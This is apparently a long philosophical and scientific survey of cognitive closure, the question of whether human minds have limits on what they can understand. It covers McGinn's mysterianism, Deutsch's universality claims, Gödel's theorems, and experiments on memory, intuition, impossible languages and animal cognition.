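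| Word processor | Bits the user must supply | Share of the book's information already inside |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | almost none |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost all |

The 57 bits come from the $19!$ (about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$) possible orders of the chapters, since $\log_2 19! \approx 57$. For the sentences, the correct number is about 52,400 bits. Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits, but that figure is a natural logarithm.

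At first, a person could express the concept CARBURETOR in the same way that someone with a keyboard could type a particular book. Nearly all the information would have to come from outside, perhaps from a class on car repair. After the class, a glance at an engine may be enough to acquire the concept. Even a change in belief counts as partly acquiring a concept. In the experiment on daxes, the participant's confidence in the hypothesis "small or red" rose from 15% to 95%, so the information needed to select it fell from 2.7 bits to less than 0.1.

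$R(c)$ can also be larger than $T(c)$. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that relativity may be an example, because people are biased towards Newton's picture of space and time and so need more information to learn the theory than it contains. If a system cannot represent a concept at all, $R(c)$ is infinite, which amounts to cognitive closure. For example, no amount of evidence would lead the indigo bunting's star-navigation mechanism to the concept CARBURETOR. Rule and Piantadosi think that $R(c)$ is never infinite for people, but this follows from their claim that people are universal, not from the scale itself.

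### Ranking every program

A universal learner would still need an inductive bias, since without one it could not go beyond its data. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a way to rank all computable hypotheses without excluding any. In one common version, each hypothesis is a program that gives probabilities for what will happen next. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and the overall probability of some data $x$ is

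$$P(x) = \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)}\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that program $p$ gives to those data. (The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

A 10-bit program starts with $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the weight of a 30-bit program. Suppose the short program treats a string of zeros and ones as tosses of a fair coin, while the long program predicts every digit correctly. Each digit doubles the weight of the long program relative to the short one, so the long program catches up after twenty digits and is about a thousand times as probable after thirty. Because no program starts with zero weight, enough evidence can raise the weight of any of them.

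Such a learner could consider every computable hypothesis. But nobody could build it, because finding the exact weights would require knowing which programs eventually give an answer and which run forever, and no general method can determine that. People can at best approximate such a learner.

### Following a program and understanding it

Several contributors to *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* object that running a program is not the same as understanding what it does. One says that, with endless paper and time, he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without understanding the result at all. Another mentions the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

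Suppose an alien understands a theory that no human does. If the alien's thinking is a computation, a person with enough paper could work through it step by step. Perhaps the person, paper and rules together would then understand the theory, but the person would only know which symbol to write next.

Deutsch wrote in 2019 that all computer programs up to then "have no idea what they are doing or why". He does not treat running programs as enough for explanation, and one contributor defends him by pointing this out. The universality of computers therefore cannot show by itself that people can understand everything, and Deutsch also needs his guess about the human program.

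A better reply is that people could make the alien's way of thinking part of their own minds. The contributor who brought up the Chinese room accepts this. He thinks that if better hardware slowly became part of his brain, so that he no longer regarded it as an external tool, his future self could come to understand anything, but might be unable to explain it to his present self. In that case, present-day humans could be unable to grasp a theory that their modified descendants understood.

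Quantum mechanics is a milder case than the Chinese room. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* mentions that Deutsch rejects the old joke that anyone who thinks they understand the theory does not. Even physicists who find it baffling know what their calculations are about and can use them to design new experiments.

### Theories that would take too long to find

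A learner that rules out no hypothesis may still never reach the right one. A computer that had tested a trillion programs a second since the Big Bang, starting with the shortest, would by now have reached programs about 97 bits long, or about twelve typed characters. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so a computer a billion times faster would get only 30 bits further.

Rule and Piantadosi's scale does not capture this difficulty, because it measures information, not time. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. The distances between the towns determine the answer, so a solver needs no other information. But Deutsch told Patel that there are many such problems that nobody could solve within the age of the universe.

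Deutsch agrees that the space of ideas is far too large to search exhaustively. He thinks people instead make progress by guessing creatively and criticising their guesses. They also build on earlier theories, as Newton did with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Einstein did with Newton's theory. This reply works well for theories that people can reach by a series of useful steps. But a theory might also be like the combination of a safe, where getting most of the digits right gains nothing. People might never find such a theory, even if they could represent it.

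Deutsch adds that without running a mind that can really think, nobody could prove which ideas it will never have. This is still much weaker than claiming that the mind will eventually have every idea worth having.

### Whether a concept is only a computation

The second step of Rule and Piantadosi's argument treats concepts as computations. But the same program could count seven sheep or seven planets, and nothing inside it determines which. If concepts get their meaning from what causes them, as Fodor held, two minds could run exactly the same computation and think about different things. A mind that could run every possible program might then still be unable to think about some things.

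Rule and Piantadosi say their argument does not depend on any theory of what gives concepts their content. Whatever gives concepts their content, the mind must have some way of telling DOG from CAT, and they think this requires a difference in computational structure. This is a good reason to think that concepts involve computations, but it does not show that the computation determines what a concept is about.

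The gap is real, but it gives little support to the claim that human minds have severe limits. If people lack a concept only because nothing has connected them to the thing it refers to, the obstacle is their situation, not their minds, and an instrument or a new experience might remove it. The objection would be more serious if some concepts required something in the mind that no computation could supply. Some philosophers think conscious experience is such a thing.

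### Minds that are better rather than faster

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster, from a "quality superintelligence", which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He draws a comparison with other animals. Chimpanzees differ from people in more than speed, and a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would probably not discover physics. Bostrom suggests that there may be useful mental abilities that no human has, just as no chimpanzee has our ability to use complex language.

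Deutsch responds to the worry that artificial minds could be to humans as humans are to insects. He argues that human minds are universal, so people could emulate any such mind, and technology could give them the same speed and memory. But emulation can be very slow. If a mind carried out a thousand trillion simple operations a second, a person working through them with a pencil at one a second would need about 32 million years to emulate one second of its thinking. The person could use a computer instead, but then the computer would be doing the thinking. Patel doubts that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains as easily as Deutsch supposes.

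Contributors to *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* have the same disagreement in general terms. One says that limited memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Another replies that people can make more memory when they need it. The reply is fair if people can think with the extra memory, but weaker if they can only store things in it.

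Bostrom and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom allows that people may be able to do indirectly whatever a superintelligence could do, provided they can eventually build one. His claim is about what each mind can do directly. Universality may well show that people have no absolute limit on what they can understand, but a quality superintelligence could still routinely understand things that no unmodified human ever would.

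### Limits on computers themselves

Even a universal computer with unlimited time and memory cannot derive every truth about whole numbers from one consistent set of axioms. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied consistent sets of axioms that a machine could list and that cover basic arithmetic. For any such set, he showed how to construct a sentence about whole numbers that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". If the axioms did prove it, they would also prove that a proof of it exists, which contradicts the sentence. So consistent axioms do not prove the sentence, which means that it is true. Mathematicians can move to a stronger system that proves it, but that system will have an unprovable truth of its own.

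In a lecture in 1951, Gödel drew a conclusion about the human mind. Either the mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that it could never solve. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, stresses that this concerns an idealised mind, without the defects of real people, and only the mathematics it could produce. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

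1. Let $K$ be the set of all arithmetical statements that the idealised mind could prove, and assume that they are all true.
2. Suppose that some machine could list exactly the statements in $K$.
3. No machine can list every truth of arithmetic without listing falsehoods too, so $K$ must leave out some truth $\varphi$.
4. The mind cannot prove that $\varphi$ is false either, because $\varphi$ is true. The problem is therefore absolutely undecidable.
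5. If no machine could list $K$, the mind surpasses every machine.

Gödel allowed that both alternatives might hold. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is beyond it, but he did not think he could prove either. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose went further and argued that Gödel's theorem shows that the mind is not a machine. They claimed that, for any machine, a person can see that its unprovable sentence is true. But the person must first know that the machine is consistent, and no general method can settle that. Cheng reports that the logician William Reinhardt made this point precise by showing that, on natural assumptions about proof and truth, the idealised mind could be a machine but could not know which machine it was.

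Penrose gave a more sophisticated argument in 1994. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) examines it in a formal system where Gödel's disjunction is provable. According to Cheng, Penrose's argument fails in that system, which can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine.

Deutsch takes the mind to be a computation, as do Rule and Piantadosi. If they are right, and the idealised human mind proves only truths, then there are truths of arithmetic that no human could prove. This limit would not be peculiar to humans, because the same reasoning applies to any alien or artificial mind that works as a machine, although different minds might be unable to prove different truths.

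The limit is also on proof, not on concepts. An undecidable statement of arithmetic would contain only ideas such as addition, multiplication and "every number", so people could understand it if it were short enough. Turing gave a similar example, a number defined from a numbered list of all possible machines. Its first digit is 1 if the first machine goes on printing digits forever and 0 if it does not, its second digit depends on the second machine in the same way, and so on. The definition is short, but no computer can work out all the digits.

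## McGinn's argument that consciousness is beyond human understanding

McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness involves a property that people cannot even form a concept of. That would put the explanation further out of reach than an unprovable statement of arithmetic, which people can at least understand. Vlerick and Boudry reject his argument but consider it the most developed and systematic case by any of the new mysterians.

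McGinn uses "consciousness" to mean experience, such as feeling a pain or seeing yellow. Brains produce experience and kidneys do not, although no single cell in either organ feels anything. He thinks that nobody has any idea how brains do this and that nobody ever will.

### The argument by elimination

McGinn's argument from 1989 goes roughly like this:

1. The brain has some natural property, which he calls P, that explains how it produces consciousness.
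2. People could arrive at the concept of P only by introspection (attending to their own experience) or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection does not reveal P.
4. Nobody can perceive P by looking at the brain.
5. Nobody can infer P from what they do perceive there.
6. People therefore cannot form the concept of P or understand the theory that explains consciousness.

McGinn defends the existence of P by comparing consciousness with life. Life came from lifeless matter, and we expect this to have a natural explanation whether or not anyone can find it. Consciousness is a later biological development, so he thinks it must have a natural explanation too. Otherwise its dependence on the brain would be a miracle or a fact with no explanation.

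People know by introspection that they are in pain, but they cannot learn by introspection how the pain depends on nerve cells. Analysing the concept of pain would not help either, just as nobody could work out how life began by reflecting on the concept of life. McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, compares introspection to studying a chair with your eyes fixed two inches from one of its arms. People can walk around a chair and touch it, but they can observe a pain only by introspection.

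A surgeon who looks at a living brain sees its colour and shape but not the patient's experiences. McGinn thinks that P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness, cannot be perceived either. He asks readers to imagine a perceptible feature of the brain that would make clear why its owner is conscious, and predicts that they will fail. He thinks this is because the senses present things arranged in space, whereas an experience does not seem to consist of smaller things arranged in space.

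Scientists also have concepts of things they cannot perceive, such as molecules. McGinn suggests that people formed the concept of a molecule by imagining objects like the ones they see, only much smaller. He thinks this fits a more general principle of "homogeneity", which says that explaining physical observations only ever introduces more physical properties. For example, a neuroscientist can explain why a muscle twitched by describing a nerve signal, and explain the signal by describing charged particles that cross a cell membrane. She never has to mention consciousness, so she never needs the property that explains it.

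McGinn has a separate argument about other animals. Bats find their way by listening to echoes, and people cannot know what this is like for the bat. A theory of how the bat's brain produces the experience would include the concept of that experience, so people could not fully understand the theory. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected in 1991 that no theory could give people the concept of an experience they have never had, so it is unfair to demand that one do so. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* answers that McGinn does not demand this, because he allows that a theory might explain the bat's experience perfectly well and still be beyond people's understanding. But even if McGinn's argument works, people might be able to explain their own experiences, because they already have the concepts for those.

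### Parts combined by laws

In 1989 McGinn thought free will was a different kind of problem from consciousness. He believed that the concept was incoherent, and that it was therefore more reasonable to deny free will than to look for a hidden explanation of it. By 1993 he thought that free will, the self, meaning and several other philosophical problems were beyond human understanding in the same way as consciousness.

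McGinn calls this position "transcendental naturalism". It applies to a question if the subject is real and as natural as anything else, but the minds asking the question cannot reach the answer. He imagines beings who cannot conceive of empty space inside an object. They can see that objects can be divided and compressed, but they cannot understand how, because the explanation involves gaps between particles. They would regard this as a deep philosophical puzzle, and some might call it a miracle, though it is elementary science for us.

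McGinn also conjectures that human minds are limited by how they make sense of things, which is by finding simple elements and the laws by which these combine and change. He calls this "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. It works well for liquids, whose behaviour people can explain by how their molecules combine, and for sentences, which are words combined by grammatical rules. But a pain does not seem to be a sum of nerve cells or their signals.

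The self poses a similar problem. A brain has two hemispheres, but McGinn thinks treating them as two detachable parts of a person leads to paradox. Meaning raises the question of how a thought can be about something. Vlerick and Boudry quote his view that free will does not fit any available conception of how the world works.

McGinn admits that he has nothing like linguists' theories of grammar to support the conjecture, and one of his footnotes counts against it. He says there that people find Newton's force of gravity and parts of quantum physics puzzling because they do not fit the pattern. But people did come up with both theories, so failing to fit the pattern seems to make a theory hard to make sense of, not impossible to find. McGinn distinguishes puzzles, where people have a good theory with a baffling element, from mysteries, where they cannot formulate a theory at all. The conjecture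 does not explain why consciousness should be a mystery and gravity only a puzzle.

His position also depends on rejecting existing theories of consciousness. Materialists hold that a pain is a certain state of the brain, and functionalists hold that it is whatever state plays a certain causal role. If either view is right, there may be no hidden property to find. McGinn thinks these theories leave out the experience itself, but he says he does not expect to persuade the people who hold them.

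### Inferring what nobody can perceive

Physics looks like a counterexample to the claim that people cannot infer P. McGinn accepts that physicists can think about things they will never perceive, so the disagreement is about where their concepts come from. His account works well for molecules but less well for electron spin, which physicists define mathematically and which is not the turning of a tiny ball. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, accuses McGinn of naive empiricism, and the accusation seems fair here.

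McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on either perception or introspection. He describes a possible mind, perhaps God's, that could solve the problem of consciousness by thinking about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers. He would say that people cannot do this because they get their concepts of the natural world from perception and introspection. But spin is a property of things in the natural world, and physicists needed mathematics to form the concept. McGinn would have to show that mathematics could not help people form a concept of P in the same way.

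McGinn's better reason for thinking that inference will fail is that we never need to mention consciousness to explain observations of the brain alone. But scientists can also record what happens in people's brains while those people report what they feel, and then ask why the brain activity and the feelings occur together. McGinn agrees that such correlations exist and that some theory must account for them.

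Gregor Mendel did something similar in the 1860s, when he introduced hereditary factors (later called genes), which he had not seen, to explain a pattern linking pea plants with their offspring. McGinn considers introspection and the study of the brain separately, so he does not rule out a concept that scientists introduce to connect them. He does say that concepts drawn from either one could never connect it to the other. This is a good reason to expect the connecting concept to be hard to find, but it does not show that people could never form it.

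### Understanding a question without its answer

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel thinks McGinn's position is incoherent. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, quotes Kriegel's claim that anyone who understands a question also understands its possible answers. For example, anyone who understands "Is the door locked?" knows that the door may be locked or unlocked. If Kriegel is right, people who understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness can also understand the answer.

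Demircioğlu replies that it takes very little to understand a question about a property. Someone can ask what physicists mean by "space-time" without having any idea what it is. Many philosophers also think that we understand the question of what it is like to be a bat but can never know the answer.

Kriegel and Dennett also use their point about questions to reject McGinn's comparison between people and other animals, since animals do not understand the questions they cannot answer. Demircioğlu replies that some of the limits animals have are unrelated to understanding questions. For instance, an animal born without colour vision would not learn what red looks like by coming to understand questions about it. People could have limits of this kind even though they have language. In a later paper, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), Demircioğlu also rejects Kriegel's direct argument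 against McGinn.

Kriegel is right that people can say what an answer would have to explain, namely why a certain kind of brain activity comes with pain rather than with pleasure or nothing. But people in 1700 could likewise say what an account of why the Sun shines would have to explain, though they lacked the concept of nuclear fusion. Physicists later acquired that concept, but not just by understanding the question, so understanding the question about consciousness does not guarantee that we can acquire the concept of P.

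McGinn could also say that people only partly understand the question. He noted in 1989 that the problem is hard even to state clearly. In a later essay, *Interrogative Closure*, he argues that the ability to ask a question comes in degrees.

### A natural property outside space

Demircioğlu (2016) defends McGinn against Kriegel, but *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* argues that the argument by elimination contradicts the claim that consciousness has a natural explanation. McGinn says that no spatial property could explain consciousness, so P, which does explain it, cannot be spatial. But McGinn regards Descartes' theory of the mind as supernatural, and Demircioğlu thinks this is because Descartes held that nothing spatial could explain consciousness. By that standard, P is not natural either. Demircioğlu adds that P could explain how the brain produces consciousness only if it had something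 important in common with the brain's ordinary properties, which is hard to imagine if they are in space and P is not.

Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn’s Mysterianism*, denies that there is a contradiction. One way to avoid it is to read McGinn as claiming only that consciousness could not arise from space as people perceive it, so that P might still belong to space as it really is. This reading fits some of what McGinn wrote, but it weakens his argument, because physicists have already formed concepts of space that go well beyond perception, such as the curved spacetime of general relativity.

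McGinn could instead accept that P is outside space and still call it natural. In 1993 he denied that the idea of something non-natural makes sense. But on that view, Descartes' immaterial soul would also count as natural if it existed, so calling P natural would tell us very little about it.

### Bewilderment and missing theories

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of closure. He concludes that people cannot produce the true theory of consciousness, but they think his evidence shows at most that people could not grasp it intuitively. For example, he writes that the head spins and that no explanation suggests itself. Many good scientific theories have offended common sense, so people might find the true theory of consciousness and still find it counterintuitive. Vlerick and Boudry also complain that McGinn hardly looks at neuroscience, and they suggest that the problem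 itself may rest on a mistaken intuition. In that case, failing to solve it would not be evidence of a limit on human minds, just as failing to explain how an immortal soul enters the body is not.

The accusation applies to part of McGinn's argument. When he asks readers to imagine a perceptible property that would remove the mystery, he is testing what would satisfy them. Newton's contemporaries would have failed a similar test about gravity. But his claim about inference is about which concepts people can form and does not depend on how puzzled anyone feels.

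McGinn considered a possibility much like the one Vlerick and Boudry say he overlooked. People might already have the right explanation of consciousness and still find it baffling, because they know about brains through perception and about experiences through introspection. He rejected this because people have no trouble understanding a connection between something they see and something they touch. This is not a very good comparison, since sight and touch both present things in space and introspection does not.

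Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020), in *McGinn'in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, defends McGinn by arguing that people do not have access to a theory unless they grasp it. Someone can own a book that contains a true scientific theory, or read Newton's physics as a seven-year-old who has just learned to read, without understanding the theory. Understanding it also requires seeing how its claims fit together and how they explain the facts. So if people could never grasp the true theory of consciousness, they would be closed to it in McGinn's sense, even if someone wrote it down for them.

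But people can understand a theory much better than this child does without finding it intuitive, as physicists do with quantum mechanics. If scientists could use a theory of consciousness as well as physicists use quantum mechanics, it would be odd to say they had no access to it. To establish closure, McGinn needs to show that people could not understand a theory of consciousness even this well, and their bewilderment is not enough to show it.

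### What McGinn's argument would establish

If the argument succeeded, people could never understand at least one truth about nature, a truth about their own brains. McGinn thinks our descendants could be more intelligent, with much larger frontal lobes, and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts of the natural world through perception and introspection. The theory they lacked might even be fairly simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language, which people understand better.

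McGinn also thinks that accepting this limit would remove the philosophical problem. People would have no reason to call consciousness a miracle or to deny that it exists, because their failure to explain it would only reflect the limits of their own minds. But even if his argument by elimination succeeds, it would not show that physics or biology contains similar mysteries, because it depends on the special difficulty of connecting experiences with things in space.

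The argument does not prove closure, and by 1993 McGinn was asking readers only to take the idea seriously. He explained that nobody could prove it directly, because showing that a problem is too hard for a certain kind of mind requires comparing the solution with what that mind can do. People can make this comparison for animals and young children when they know the solution themselves, but not for a problem that is beyond all people.

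For the same reason, the failure of McGinn's argument is only weak evidence that people have no such limits. If people are closed to some truth, they should expect to have trouble showing which truth it is. Vlerick and Boudry say they have not shown that human minds are open to everything, or even to the explanation of consciousness. Kriegel accepts that some problems may have solutions that escape us. Fodor's reason for expecting limits, that every finite mind has a structure of its own, does not depend on consciousness. People could be able to explain consciousness and still be closed to other truths, including the answers to questions they have never thought to ask.

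## What experiments on people and animals show about limits

Psychologists have measured several limits on thinking, usually for reasons unrelated to cognitive closure. They have tested how many variables people can consider at once, whether scientists ever lose their childhood intuitions, and whether people can learn grammatical rules that no human language has. Most of these limits make people slower or less accurate but do not make any idea impossible to grasp. Experiments on other animals have found abilities that some species seem to lack, but it is hard to tell from these experiments how much people are missing.

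### How many variables people can consider at once

A fertiliser might add 4 kilos to a crop of beans in wet soil but only 1 kilo in dry soil. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of the fertiliser depends on the soil. Its size is the difference between the two effects, 4 − 1 = 3 kilos. If that difference is 1 kilo for wheat, there is a three-way interaction of 3 − 1 = 2 kilos. Each new variable adds another layer of differences between differences. If every variable has two values, three variables give 8 combinations and five give 32.

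Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, used interactions like these to test the limits of human thinking. They chose interactions because people usually simplify a complicated problem by breaking it into parts, but nobody can find a five-way interaction by looking at two or three of the variables at a time. Thirty academics who were used to this kind of data looked at graphs of made-up variables and completed sentences describing the interactions.

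The participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article about the experiment, some participants said they "kept losing information". Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four variables together.

The participants had every concept they needed, so this limit is implementational in Kukla's sense. It also applies only to people working without aids. Calculating a five-way interaction on paper is tedious but easy, since it only requires adding 16 of the 32 numbers and subtracting the other 16.

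Later research on working memory gives similar numbers. In 2010 the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the capacity of young adults at three to five chunks. Wei Ji Ma, Masud Husain and Paul Bays argued in 2014 that even an unaided brain may have no fixed limit on the number of items it can hold, because people can spread their memory over more items and remember each less precisely.

Practice can also greatly improve a person's memory for one kind of material. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student had learned to repeat back 79 digits after more than 200 hours of practice. The student, a keen runner, grouped the digits into running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six, so he had learned to use his memory better but had not increased its capacity.

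Halford said in a University of Queensland announcement (2005) that a worker overloaded with variables may switch to a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision. Scientists could make the same mistake with a theory. Newton's law of gravity relates four quantities, but doubling one of the masses doubles the force whatever the distance, so a student can learn what each quantity does separately. But if some part of nature depended on ten variables that nobody could separate like this, people might settle for a simpler theory that was false.

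### Intuitions that education does not erase

Children tend to think that the Sun goes round the Earth and that air is empty space. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel studied what happens to such ideas when people learn the science. In their 2012 experiment, described in Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, 150 college students judged as quickly as possible whether 200 statements were true. Half the statements agreed with intuition, such as "the Moon revolves around the Earth". The others had the same form but contradicted intuition, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun". Students took almost half a second longer on average to judge the counterintuitive ones.

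The table gives some results from an earlier version with 65 students, which Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, reported.

| Subject | Correct on intuitive statements | Correct on counterintuitive statements | Extra time for counterintuitive statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Living things | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
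| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |

The students did about as well as if they had guessed on the counterintuitive statements about evolution and mechanics. Many of them had probably never learned the scientific theory properly, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what people can learn. The delays are more interesting because most of them remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. They concluded that the students still had their old theories and had to suppress them.

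Scientific American mentions two findings against another possible explanation, that people learn counterintuitive ideas less well. The students with the most correct answers were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements. In a different experiment, biology professors took longer to classify plants as living, although they knew that plants are alive.

Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, repeated the test with 104 younger adults and 48 older ones. The average delay was 0.36 seconds for the younger group and 0.69 seconds for the older group, who were also slower in general. The ten science professors in the older group were more accurate than the others, but counterintuitive statements still delayed them by 0.46 seconds. This is only modest evidence that expertise does not remove the conflict, because the sample is small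 and a geologist, for example, may not think much about germs or fractions.

Teaching helps people judge counterintuitive statements more accurately. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial about either life or matter. It corrected common misconceptions, such as the idea that whatever moves by itself is alive. In the subject they were taught, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The extra time students took to judge counterintuitive statements also fell slightly, but it fell by about as much in the subject they were not taught, which suggests that they had just got used to the task.

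If these experiments show a limit, it is a soft limit on how easily people use a theory. All the participants could understand that air has weight, and most answered correctly. Newton was troubled by a similar intuition, that objects can affect each other only through contact, but he still found the law of gravity.

### Scientists and purpose-based explanations

Some intuitions concern what counts as an explanation. Young children readily accept that it rains so that flowers can drink. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested whether physical scientists are still inclined to explain nature in terms of purpose. They asked scientists to judge statements such as "moss forms around rocks in order to stop soil erosion", either with no time limit or within 3.2 seconds. Under time pressure, the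 scientists were 14 percentage points less accurate on such statements, but only 3 points less accurate on control statements, which were clearly true or clearly false.

Rottman and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in China to see whether the tendency depends on Western religion and philosophy. They found much the same result, with scores falling 14 points on the purpose-based statements and 6 on the controls. Kelemen and her colleagues think that people everywhere default to explaining things by their purposes, and that education only teaches them to suppress this tendency.

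But haste could make people more likely to accept false statements of any kind. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, compared the purpose-based statements with all the control statements and, separately, with only the false ones, such as "houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark". In their first study, with 200 people in the main analysis, time pressure raised the error rate on purpose-based statements from 38% to 55%. On the false controls it rose from 5% to 14%, a smaller increase in percentage points but nearly three times as many errors. Relative to how much people's scores varied, time pressure had a larger effect on the false controls. A second study with students gave the same result.

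Roberts and colleagues also looked at how long people took to answer when they had no time limit. If rejecting a purpose-based explanation requires people to suppress an intuition, it should take longer than accepting one. In their first study, people took about 4.5 seconds to reject one and 4.4 seconds to accept one, but the difference was not significant.

This criticism weakens the case that scientists secretly believe in purposes, but not the case that purpose-based explanations appeal to people, since participants with unlimited time still accepted 38% of them. The scientists' own discipline explains rocks and stars without purposes, so their bias at most leads them to overrate purpose-based explanations, without preventing them from considering others.

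### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky's theory of grammar makes the stronger prediction that children never consider certain rules. Researchers cannot ethically raise a child on an invented language, so they have taught such rules to adults instead.

Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could use more than fifteen languages but had a low nonverbal IQ and could not look after himself. In the early 1990s they and Jamal Ouhalla taught him Berber, which he learned quickly and enjoyed. They also taught him Epun, a language they had invented. Some of its rules were normal and others broke the principles that linguists think all languages follow. For example, emphasising a sentence in Epun meant adding an ending to its third word, whatever that word was.

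The researchers expected that Christopher would fail to learn the unnatural rules because he relied on his language faculty, and that ordinary undergraduates would work them out using general intelligence. They were partly right, since the undergraduates coped better than Christopher with some of the unnatural rules. But the undergraduates, like Christopher, failed to discover the rule about the third word.

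The rule is easy to understand once stated. According to Chomsky, people also easily discover such rules when they think they are solving a puzzle, but not when they think they are learning a language. The undergraduates probably failed because they were looking for a grammatical rule and did not think of counting words. If so, the ideas a person can consider depend partly on what kind of problem they think they are solving.

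In *Broca's area and the language instinct* (2003), Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same words. One invented rule put the word for "not" at a fixed position in the sentence, counting from the start. Participants learned both kinds of rule. As they got better at the real rules, activity increased in part of Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, but this did not happen with the invented rules. The result suggests that people learned the invented rules by other means, though this kind of brain scan cannot show what those means were. The undergraduates who learned Epun did worse on a similar rule, perhaps because the researchers taught it differently.

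Andrea Moro, one of Musso's co-authors, later published a conversation with Chomsky. The introduction to an extract from it, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, credits Moro's experiments with proving that some languages are impossible for the brain. This is misleading because the participants did learn the rules, which were at most impossible for one system in the brain.

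These results are good evidence for Vlerick's view that a limit on one way of representing something need not be a limit on the whole mind. Even if Chomsky is right about grammar, people can think about an impossible grammar and describe exactly what makes it impossible, as linguists did when they invented Epun. But a counting rule is an easy case, because people already have the concepts of counting and of a word. A theory that one faculty can't form would still be out of reach if no other faculty could supply its concepts.

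Chomsky has also said that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on English and on altered versions of it, such as one with shuffled words and one with a marker placed a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned real English more efficiently. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues found a less consistent difference across twelve languages, and Imry Ziv and colleagues found no general difference. These tests measure how easily a learner without a human brain learns a language, so they do not show which rules people can consider.

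### Squares that look special to people

Tests that compare species sometimes find a difference in something very simple. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people six four-sided shapes at a time. Five were the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and one had a corner in the wrong place. People made far fewer mistakes in finding the odd one out when the other five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. This was true of French adults, young children, and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling.

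Baboons learned to pick the odd one out among pictures of ordinary things and could do the same with new ones. But with the four-sided shapes, they did not do clearly better when the shapes were regular. A computer model of basic visual processing predicted the baboons' mistakes well. To predict the humans' mistakes, the researchers needed a model that also used properties such as right angles and parallel sides. They suggested that people describe shapes to themselves in a kind of mental language that baboons may lack.

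Four years later, Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder gave a similar test to two carrion crows and published the results as *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (2025). The crows first learned to peck at the odd one out among simple shapes. With four-sided shapes, they did better when the shapes had features such as right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. The sample was small, but it is enough to show that the ability to recognize geometric regularity is not unique to humans.

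The crows may lack a concept of a right angle and only be good at seeing symmetry. The baboons might be able to learn about right angles with different training, since the experiment tested what they noticed without being taught to look for it. Closure would require that they be unable to learn about right angles.

### The prime-number maze

In his conversation with Moro, Chomsky repeats his claim that a rat could never learn a maze based on prime numbers. He cites no experiment, and there may never have been one. The claim is very plausible, but a test would be harder to design than it sounds.

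A rat could be put in a corridor with numbered junctions, where it must turn right at the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19) and left at the others. It might memorize all these turns, as rats do with other complicated mazes. To test whether it had learned the rule, the experimenter would have to add new junctions. If these were numbered 20 to 30, a rat that always turned left would be correct at nine of the eleven, so only right turns at 23 and 29 would suggest that it had learned the rule.

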